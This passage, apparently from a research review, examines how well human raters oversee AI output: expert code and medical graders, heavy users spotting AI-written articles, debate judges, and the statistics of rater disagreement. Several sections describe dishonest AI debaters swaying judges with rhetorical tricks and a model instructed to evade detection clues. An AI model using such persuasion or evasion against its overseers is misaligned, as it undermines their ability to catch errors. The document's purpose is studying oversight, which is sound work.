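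McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they did worse. They put the shortness of the reviews first, then missing knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of some bugs. So general experience with Python did not replace knowledge of the relevant library, and even that knowledge seemed to matter less than how many problems a reviewer made the effort to list.

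The critics listed more problems than people did, but they also raised many more false alarms, including bugs that did not exist. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. The tool made up for some of the contractors' lack of thoroughness and knowledge, and the contractors caught some of its false alarms.

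The critics also found problems in answers that nobody had tampered with. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a critique might itself make a rater more likely to find fault. But they suggest that raters who work alone miss some flaws.

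The study did not compare contractors with more and less experience, so it can't show whether ten years of Python experience would have been better than five. McAleese and colleagues thought it "surely possible" to find people who could outperform their critic models.

### Physicians as graders

Medical questions often have no answer key, so researchers treat physicians' judgements as the standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Typically, two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

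Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so pairs would agree in about 65% of cases by chance alone. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.38, as measured by kappa. A developer who hires a single physician to grade each answer will get labels that another physician would often reverse.

Few of these splits came from consistently strict or lenient physicians, as differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were also about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording as in cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This suggests that a developer could reduce some disagreement by giving physicians fuller cases.

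Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they graded cases in their own specialty. But the data did not include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred them from the cases each one had graded, a crude method that could easily hide a real effect. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because when a specialist spots an error that a generalist misses, the two disagree.

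Physicians' agreement on scores varies a great deal with the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) found that physicians gave matching scores on 95% of answers about how to manage a patient, but on only 67% of answers to a set of diagnostic cases scored on a 19-point scale. Some of this gap comes from the scale, because a longer one leaves more room to differ. Frontier models graded the same answers, and on the diagnostic cases Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time and GPT-5 only 30%.

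The researchers then trained a smaller model on scores from just two of those diagnostic cases, 93 scored answers in all, and its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61%. Since two cases can't teach a model much medicine, it probably learned how this panel used its scale, which a physician joining the panel would also have to learn.

Other models agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. On the HealthBench judgements, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a score of 0.698 for a mid-sized open model and 0.672 for the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's higher score doesn't show that it knows more medicine, because the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

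None of these physician studies had laypeople grade the same answers, so they can't show how much medical knowledge adds. A developer would need to know that before paying for physicians. A fair comparison would need to give both groups the same pay and time, and to use errors that had been established without relying on either group's opinion.

### Errors in the output of newer models

As models improve, their remaining errors are likely to be harder to find. Suppose an older model makes 10 obvious and 10 subtle errors in every 100 answers. A novice catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and an expert catches 95% and 60%. Overall, the novice catches 60% of the errors and the expert 78%. If a newer model makes only 1 obvious and 5 subtle errors in every 100 answers, their overall catch rates fall to 40% and 66%, even though their skills have not changed.

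The expert's lead has grown from about 18 percentage points to 26, but the expert now catches only 1.6 extra errors per 100 answers instead of 3.5. Each extra error caught therefore costs the developer more than twice as much in expert pay. The expense would be justified mainly where a single missed error can do great harm, as in medicine or security.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound assessments. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of a medical AI called AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that can't include errors they all overlooked. Cardiologists who worked with the system caught most of the reported errors, and many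 were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

In translation, AI systems have gone from finding far fewer errors than professionals to finding more. In Riley and colleagues' study, professional translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as automatic systems based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the newer study by Popov and colleagues, a combination of three 2026 models found 82.0% of the serious errors that professionals had marked, compared with 65.3% for another professional. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) likewise found models more sensitive to subtle errors than human annotators in many cases. In the Russian study, the models' marks matched a professional's about as often as another professional's marks did, which suggests that the models' stricter marking did not simply produce more false alarms.

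The professionals still did better than the combined models at picking the stronger of two translations. They agreed with one another 75.3% of the time, while the combined models agreed with them 69.3% of the time. However, the translations came from systems such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and professionals may find it harder to choose between translations by the models of late 2026.

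## Familiarity with AI output and resistance to persuasive wrong answers

People who read a lot of AI output might learn how it tends to go wrong, whatever their own field. The best evidence that heavy use produces a skill comes from experiments in which people decide whether a person or a model wrote an article. Experiments in which people judge arguments are closer to AI oversight but give much less evidence that experience helps. Neither kind of experiment uses ordinary preference data.

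### Heavy users and AI-written articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A model had written the other half from the same headlines and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice. They had no training, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. These are the results for the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the AI articles:

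| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly called AI | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who often used models for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |
| Four who did not | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |

The four did barely better than chance but were nearly as confident as the five. The five went on to read four more batches. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a piece by OpenAI's o1-Pro about a possible undiscovered planet.

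The two groups interpreted some of the same features differently. The four took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the five knew which particular words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The four expected people to write more grammatically than models, but the human articles had more grammatical errors. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which caused many of their false alarms. The five noticed larger patterns too, such as lists that always had three items, vaguely optimistic endings, and quoted experts who all sounded like the rest of the article. One saw that the models kept reusing the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

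Writing or editing for a living doesn't seem to explain the gap, because three of the four low scorers did that too. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day, though not for writing. This fits the Czech experiment on AI text, in which frequent AI use made no detectable difference. The gap may come from closely reading text that one knows a model wrote. People who edit AI drafts know where the text came from, so their work gives them labelled examples. If close reading does explain the gap, the five had a good deal of informal training before the study began.

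### How the researchers found the five

Russell and colleagues began with five people, one of whom, a freelance editor who used AI daily, scored almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people who had edited AI text, used models often and worked as editors or writers. These ten first judged five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of them got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the first batch, where four reached the 90% pass mark. Those four and the original high scorer became the "experts".

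The comparison in the first batch is therefore partly circular, because nobody who scored below 90% could count as an expert. The later batches are a fairer test. The averages below are calculated from the published individual scores, with one reader, Annotator 3, shown separately.

| Who wrote the AI articles | Caught by Annotator 3 | Caught by the other four | False alarms, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
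| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 93.3% | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| o1-Pro | 16.7% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid AI habits | 0% | 92.5% | 7.3% |

Four of the five kept up their performance on new articles, so luck in the first batch can't explain their scores. But the selection process does undermine the idea that heavy users in general are this good, since six of the ten recruits with the right background did not qualify. Some of those six may have been unlucky, because a person who gets such hard articles right 80% of the time would still fail a five-article trial about one time in four. Even so, a developer who hired on background alone should expect a much more mixed group. Testing people would work better, and at the study's rate of $2 an article, a batch of 60 would cost $120.

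### When the models change

o1-Pro often used contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", and Annotator 3 took these as signs of a human author. This reader had not mentioned formality at all when explaining judgements on the previous two batches, but did so in 67% of explanations for the first o1-Pro batch. The reader's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 16.7% and then to zero, and without feedback there was no way to find out.

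Another reader had trouble with Claude, catching 80% of its articles but also labeling 30% of the human ones as AI. This person had never used Claude and relied more than the others on a list of AI words, which differ between models. Three other readers who had never used Claude caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so familiarity with one model can evidently carry over to another. It failed to carry over for the two readers who relied most on surface features, but a pattern in two people may not hold more widely.

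The majority vote hid both problems. If one reader is always wrong about AI articles and the other four are each right 92.5% of the time, at least three of the four will still be right on about 97% of articles. A developer who looked only at the panel's verdicts would not notice that one member had stopped contributing, and a developer who gave each item to a single rater would have no other votes to correct that rater's mistakes.

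To make the last batch harder to detect, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guide and told o1-Pro to avoid everything in it. Four readers still caught nearly all the articles, while GPT-4o, using the same guide, caught only 1 in 30. The readers may know more than they managed to write down, like the nurses Kahneman and Klein describe. GPT-4o may also have been bad at applying the guide. All the models in the experiment date from 2024, and one reader's skill did not carry over even from GPT-4o to o1-Pro, so the others' skill may not carry over to newer models either.

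### Recognising a style and finding a mistake

None of this shows that heavy users are better at finding a model's errors. The five mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and factual accuracy in only 7%. Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate. One reader did object that an article had called the "quad axel" another name for the backflip, but noticing that error takes some knowledge of figure skating, not just familiarity with AI.

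A preference rater usually knows that a model wrote both answers, so recognising AI style does not help them pick the better one, and it can even make their judgments worse. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers contain an error, and that stock AI phrases appear in 80% of both the flawed and the sound answers. A rater who flags every answer containing those phrases will catch 8 of the 10 flawed answers but also flag 72 sound ones.

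Familiarity helps only when the rater knows features that are more common in flawed answers than in sound ones. Suppose an oddly precise citation appears in 60% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. A rater who properly checks every such citation will find 6 of the 10 errors after looking up 15 answers. In the lease example, a heavy user might suspect the statute for this reason and look it up without knowing any property law. But the readers in the experiment may or may not have had this knowledge, and it would go out of date whenever a new model made some other mistake instead of inventing citations.

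A rater who knows that a polished argument came from a model still has to work out whether it is right. This matters most when a wrong answer is persuasive, as with the errors that raters often accepted from models trained on approval.

### Debate judges with regular feedback

Debate, the method that Khan and colleagues tested, is meant to help with that, because each side attacks the other's case. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were mainly people standing in for future AI systems. The 19 participants took turns arguing and judging, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

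Judges gave a probability for each answer, and a scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities. A judge who put 90% on the right answer lost 0.15 points, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer lost 3.3. Judges also lost a small amount for each extra round. After every debate, the judge learned the correct answer. The group also met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and in 74% of cases with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This ten-point gap is a difference between formats, so it doesn't show what feedback or practice added. Experience may have contributed to the gap, because the researchers introduced the single adviser four months after the debates began, when the judges already had plenty of practice with debates.

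Judges remained overconfident despite feedback. When they were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate, they were right 88% of the time. They may have had too little practice for feedback to correct this, since the 413 sessions come to only about 22 per participant.

Judges also differed in accuracy. The top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this was probably luck. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates judges' skill from chance. Under this model, a typical judge is right in about 86% of debates, a judge one standard deviation better in about 90%, and a judge one standard deviation worse in about 79%.

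The same model puts the corresponding range at roughly 52% to 97% for sessions where GPT-4 was the only adviser. That setting is the closest to ordinary oversight, and the choice of judge seems to matter most there. But the estimate rests on just 76 sessions, and the study can't show whether the better judges had learned something or were good from the start. The group's discussions did produce advice a newcomer could use, such as asking an adviser for evidence against the other answer, which makes "it's not in the story" a less convenient reply.

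Michael and colleagues went through the debates that judges got wrong and recorded one or more causes for each:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
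| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| The judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% |

The researchers thought that more training for judges or stronger debaters could reduce the most common errors. For judges who stopped too early, they proposed a simpler rule that would require another round after the first one or after a change of mind. If the rule had corrected every such verdict, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, close to the 92.5% they considered the practical ceiling. A developer could apply this rule to novices on their first day. Judges with debating experience, regular feedback and group discussions still made these mistakes, although they incurred a small penalty for every extra round.

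### Experience against rhetorical tricks

The most direct test of whether experienced judges resist persuasion had discouraging results. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: needless length, impressive jargon, a logical fallacy, or constant references to its own opening account. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

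People chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when it used a trick and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. Using a trick therefore raised a side's chance of being chosen by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half of that difference (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six language models towards the side using it and none away from it, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

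Before the debate, participants reported how much experience they had of judging debates, taking part in them and solving mysteries. None of these was associated with higher accuracy. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them little, although with this many comparisons the difference could easily be chance. People more familiar with the particular trick, on a seven-point scale, were just as likely to side with the trickster.

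These results are weaker than they sound. The last estimate has a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.14 per point, so across the scale's six-point range, familiarity could cut the odds by more than half or more than double them. Even if half of the participants had judging experience and were ten percentage points more accurate than the rest, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

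The measures of experience were also crude. Participants rated their own experience, and someone who has judged school debates may call that extensive. They rated their familiarity with the tricks only after giving their verdict. Each person gave one scored verdict, so the researchers could not identify consistently good participants and ask what they had in common, as Russell and colleagues did. Participants had one practice debate with feedback beforehand, which is too little to show what months of feedback might do.

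Skill could make little difference on this task. Across all the debates, people were right about 52% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 29% on one story to 72% on another. They did better when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). When most people do worse than guessing on a story, the debate has probably given them poor evidence, and an experienced judge may have no better evidence to use.

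Liu and colleagues also asked people afterwards whether they had noticed biased debating. Of those who read a debate with a trick in it, 55% said yes, but so did 49% of those whose debate had none. The 30% who correctly named the side using the trick had chosen that side less often than other people had (48% of the time compared with 63%), either because they noticed the trick or because people who had already rejected a side were readier to call it biased. They were no more accurate about the culprit, though, because the tricks helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so discounting whichever side used them would lose about as many right verdicts as it gained. Teaching raters to recognise manipulation may therefore make them harder to sway without making their verdicts more accurate.

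The evidence people used seemed to matter more than their prior experience. Those who based their explanation on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Much of that gap comes from differences in difficulty between the stories, since almost no one based their explanation on physical evidence in the two hardest ones. But in the story of a missing necklace, people who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with 4 of 16 for the others.

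### Novices and practised judges compared

People with no judging experience can still reach more accurate answers by judging a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 507 people without expertise in the topics, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about their topic. Each person took part in one of several formats. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. A single AI adviser produced no improvement. People who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

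Taken together, the debate studies seem to favour practised judges:

| Study | Judges' preparation | Accuracy after debates |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A week of practice with answers, then screening | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly experienced debaters, with the answer after every debate | 84% |
| Carro and colleagues | None reported, one debate each | 57.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | One practice debate, then one verdict | About 52% |

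The judges had very different material, so the gap of roughly 30 points should not be credited to practice. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could question the debaters and rely on software-checked quotations. Judges of the detective debates could do neither, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often believed guilty. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters argued about science and technology without a shared text to settle the matter. To find out how much practice contributes, researchers would have to give practised judges and novices the same debates and have each person judge enough of them to tell skill from luck.

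## What experience does to disagreement between raters

Developers can ask several people to rate the same answer and combine their verdicts, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the label. How well this works depends on why the raters disagree and whether they make the same mistakes. Training can make every rater more accurate and still make their combined verdict worse if they come to share the same mistakes. The evidence below comes mostly from preference data, harm ratings and expert reviews of research proposals, with some older work on hate speech and simulated robots.

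### Why raters disagree

Suppose both answers to the tenant's question give the right notice period, but A is brief, while B is sympathetic and suggests seeing a lawyer. Two raters might disagree because one was careless, skimming the answers and clicking at random. They might also disagree because the instructions are ambiguous, asking for the more "helpful" answer, which one rater takes to mean informative and the other supportive. Or they might understand the task in the same way but have a real difference of view about whether a chatbot should send people to lawyers.

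*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, including carelessness and misunderstood instructions, from legitimate variation between people. It cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements purely to error.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recorded experts explaining their disagreements to each other. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a language model, then discussed their differences in pairs. The table shows the main causes of 129 disagreements:

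| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
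| Other | 19% |

Differences of view caused about 44% of the disagreements, misreading 17%, unclear wording 11% and missing knowledge 9%. These shares are rough because a language model summarised the conversations and sorted them by cause. Domain expertise should most directly reduce the disagreements caused by missing knowledge.

### What experience can reduce

The studies of long-serving raters give little sign that tenure reduces carelessness, and the students who labelled tweets in Setswana seemed to become less attentive. Practice also can't give people opinions about things that don't matter to them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper examines 44 cases in which someone scored the same content at least 15 points apart, and classifies 25 of them as reflecting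 no underlying preference. That classification relied on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about.

Domain expertise may help when the wording of an item hides its meaning. In the same paper, raters scored the harm of two differently worded requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Nearly a quarter gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, and one rater gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. A nuclear engineer would probably recognise that the requests were equivalent, although the study did not test this.

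Training helps most when instructions are ambiguous, but only while the instructions stay the same. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that raters with detailed written definitions of harm still made some of the same mistakes. For example, they flagged death threats that had no identifiable target because they didn't work through the definition. According to the paper, better training would probably reduce such mistakes, but the definitions change too often to retrain everyone each time. Long tenure could even hurt if raters keep applying a definition they learned months ago.

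Real differences of view are more stable than careless mistakes. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Any two of them agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.41. Given one answer and its explanation, a program correctly identified which of the four had written it 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given 50 answers from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from writing habits, such as the length of explanations, so a recognisable rater doesn't necessarily have a distinctive view.

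A developer can find careless raters by showing them the same items twice, but this won't separate a real difference of view from a misunderstanding. A rater who misunderstands "helpful" to mean "informative" will still answer consistently. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask raters to explain their choices, then clarify the instructions and see which disagreements remain.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

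Early work on preference data mostly treated disagreement as noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a summarisation project in which researchers worked closely with raters to align their judgements, and reached 77% agreement with them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Even after this screening, the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

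Agreement between raters is useful because a reward model gives each answer one score, and a developer needs its model to apply one policy on dangerous requests. If raters disagree because they are careless, their errors also make the data harder to learn from.

Xu and colleagues argue the opposite, that preserving variation between people is a goal in itself and not just a way to improve performance. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on one pair of answers and 60 to 40 on another. A majority vote records both simply as wins and discards how contested each choice was. By the formula that reward models use, the 95–5 split corresponds to a score gap of about 2.9 and the 60–40 split to only 0.4.

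Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to recruit raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and to publish individual labels. When a system must reach one decision, they suggest recording the dissenting reasons, as courts do. They accept that this costs more, and that legitimate variation is hard to tell from error in practice.

Accuracy scores can favour one view without anyone intending it. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 people labelled tweets for sexist and misogynistic hate speech. Their political leanings and sexist attitudes affected their accuracy, which the study measured as agreement with experts. A low score could mean that a rater had misread a tweet or disagreed with the experts about sexism. A developer who dismissed the low scorers would remove both kinds of rater, and those who remained would agree more with each other.

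Neither position holds for a whole dataset. The length of a notice period is a matter of fact, so raters should agree on it more as they gain experience. Whether an answer should be brief or sympathetic is partly a matter of taste, and if raters come to agree on that after training, the developer has probably taught them its own taste. It may have good reason to do so, but then it shouldn't present the labels as the public's preferences.

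### What random errors cost

Random errors shrink the lead of the better-liked answer. An error rate of e multiplies that lead by 1 − 2e, so reversing a quarter of labels at random cuts a lead of 60 percentage points to 30.

The random scatter in the results stays about the same size, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect a lead half as large, a developer therefore needs about four times as many labels:

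labels needed ∝ 1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Error rate | Labels needed for each error-free label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 15% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 40% | 25 |

Cutting the error rate from 25% to 15% about halves the number of labels needed. If experienced raters made that much difference, a developer could pay them nearly twice as much per label and break even. The same ten-point cut saves fewer labels when raters are already good. Going from 15% to 5% saves 0.8 labels for each error-free label they would replace, compared with 2.0 for going from 25% to 15%.

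The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, but the harm they do depends on which pairs raters get wrong and what the model has to learn. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people comparing video game clips made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but did serious damage in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

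Developers can also reduce random errors by collecting several labels per pair. If three raters each make mistakes 25% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong 15.6% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the raters tend to be wrong about the same pairs.

### How better raters can make a worse panel

Suppose raters score each answer on a numerical scale and the developer averages their scores. Variance measures the typical squared size of an error, here for errors that average zero. If one rater's errors have variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation c, the average of n raters has this error variance:

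v × (1 + (n − 1) × c) / n

The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of size v and n(n − 1) cross terms of size c × v. Averaging the scores divides that total by n², which gives the formula.

Now suppose that training reduces v from 1 to 0.7, but raises c from 0.1 to 0.4 because everyone learns the same rules and the same mistakes:

| Number of raters | Error variance before training | Error variance after training |
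|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With these illustrative numbers, training helps if a developer uses one or two raters per answer and hurts if the developer uses three or more. No number of trained raters would do better than five untrained ones. If training raised the correlation only to 0.25, a panel of five would be exactly as accurate as before.

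Each rater's error has an individual part and a part shared by all raters. In this example, training cuts the variance of the individual part from 0.9 to 0.42 but raises the variance of the shared part from 0.1 to 0.28. Averaging removes only the individual part, so as a developer buys more labels, their average approaches an answer that still contains the shared error.

The developer would not detect the loss of accuracy by measuring agreement between raters. The variance of the difference between two raters' scores, 2v(1 − c), falls from 1.8 to 0.84, so raters would agree much more closely while the five-person average became less accurate. The higher agreement that Bayerl and Paul found among intensively trained annotators could hide such a loss.

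Majority votes have the same problem, because adding raters can make a wrong verdict more likely. If a misleading guideline gives each rater a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer to an item, a majority of 5 raters is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

Raters can start to share errors after very little instruction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video showing what an AI agent could do significantly shifted people's preferences about its behaviour. The paper recommends such videos, as long as they represent how the agent behaves. An unrepresentative video would push all its viewers in the same direction, so averaging their labels would not correct the shift.

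A developer can look for shared errors by testing several raters on items with independent gold labels and checking how often they miss the same ones. Recruiting raters with different backgrounds, or having different people train them, might keep their mistakes from overlapping. Slightly less accurate raters would be worth accepting if their mistakes differed enough from one another.

### Training only on labels that raters agree on

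If high agreement reliably indicated good data, a developer could improve a model by discarding pairs that raters disagree on. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this on a simulated two-legged walker. For each pair of clips, 50 people judged which clip showed better standing, walking or running. The researchers then trained walkers on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means a walker did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

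| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Randomly selected pairs did better than high-agreement pairs on standing and walking, and the difference on running was small enough to be noise. Low-agreement pairs did worst on every task, so agreement is some indication of quality. But selecting for high agreement probably also favours easy pairs, and a model needs difficult ones too. Wu's experiments with reversed labels also suggested that reward models learn a great deal from close pairs.

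Metcalf and colleagues also compared people's labels with labels computed from the true reward. In the first round, the walkers trained on people's labels did better on all three tasks. The researchers attribute this to people marking some pairs as ties, which the computed labels never included.

Agreement between people rose over the ten rounds, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. Yet after the last round, the walkers trained on people's labels fell behind those trained on computed labels, scoring 0.61 on standing compared with 0.96. The rise in agreement may not reflect learning, because the clips changed as the walkers improved. But the results show that agreement can rise while labels become less useful. It's uncertain whether this holds for language models, since people can judge a stumbling figure much more easily than legal advice.

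### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer can instead keep contested items and remove unreliable raters. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead of comparing them with an expert. This does not directly penalise unusual opinions, but removing raters can still change which opinions the data contain.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in PluriHarms, where people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters therefore made the labels stricter, which changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent raters had held the same opinions and only made random errors, removing them should have had little effect on the average.

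The scale may explain some of this gap. Two scores count as conflicting only if they differ by at least 15 points, so a rater who gives almost everything 95 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale. The filter may therefore favour people with extreme standards, whether or not their judgements are better.

These prompts have no gold labels, so the 18.6% could be corrections, new errors or changes of policy. The paper does not show whether filtering would improve a reward model. A developer worried about dangerous answers might welcome the stricter labels, but one whose model already refuses too many harmless requests would not.

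Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent ratings by recruiting more consistent people, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the difference in consistency between raters. The researchers also found inconsistency among raters who passed attention checks, so screening with these checks would not remove it.

### Activists and amateurs on hate speech

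Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared expert and amateur labels on 6,909 tweets. The experts were feminist and anti-racism activists, and the amateurs were crowdworkers recruited without any selection. The experts were less likely to label a tweet as racist, sexist or both. They did so for about 15% of the tweets, compared with about 26% for the amateurs' majority vote.

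Agreement between the amateurs' majority vote and the experts was low (kappa 0.34), but it rose to 0.70 on tweets where the amateurs were unanimous. Waseem suggests asking experts to concentrate on the tweets that amateurs disagree about, which would save a lot of expert time. However, the unanimous tweets are probably easier, and experts would never see those that all the amateurs mislabeled in the same way.

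Programs trained on the experts' labels scored about 91 on a combined measure of missed and wrongly flagged tweets, compared with 86 for programs trained on the amateurs' labels. This is weak evidence that the expert labels were better, because Waseem tested each program against labels from the same group it had learned from. The experts also marked more tweets as harmless, which made their labels easier to predict. A program that called every tweet harmless would score 78 on the experts' labels and 71 on the amateurs', a wider gap than between the trained programs.

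The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the experts could skip tweets they were unsure about. It also treats the activists as a single rater, so it can't show how much they disagreed among themselves. Knowledgeable people do seem to differ. Waseem and a colleague had previously labelled some of the same tweets, and those labels had an average kappa of only 0.14 with the new ones. Most of the disagreements were over tweets that the earlier labels marked as hate speech and the new ones did not.

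Clearer definitions are an obvious remedy for disagreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues asked two groups of internet users to judge messages about the European refugee crisis, and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. According to Waseem, they concluded that reliable labels would require significantly better definitions and guidelines.

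### Experts judging safety research

The researchers in *TASTE* had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each of 135 proposals from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their scores and revise them. Baig and colleagues measured how often each researcher's preferences between proposals matched those of the two people in the other pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
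|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Relevant experience did not produce much agreement. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than coin flips would, and discussion did not raise the overall rate. They clearly agreed only on comparisons where they were strongly confident after discussion. There were just 65 of these comparisons, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

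The other pair had not heard the discussion, so the 68% agreement can't come from partners persuading each other to share a view. Averaging partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, which suggests that discussion itself raised agreement, perhaps by exposing misreadings. A developer could similarly have raters discuss hard items in small separate groups, then compare the groups' verdicts.

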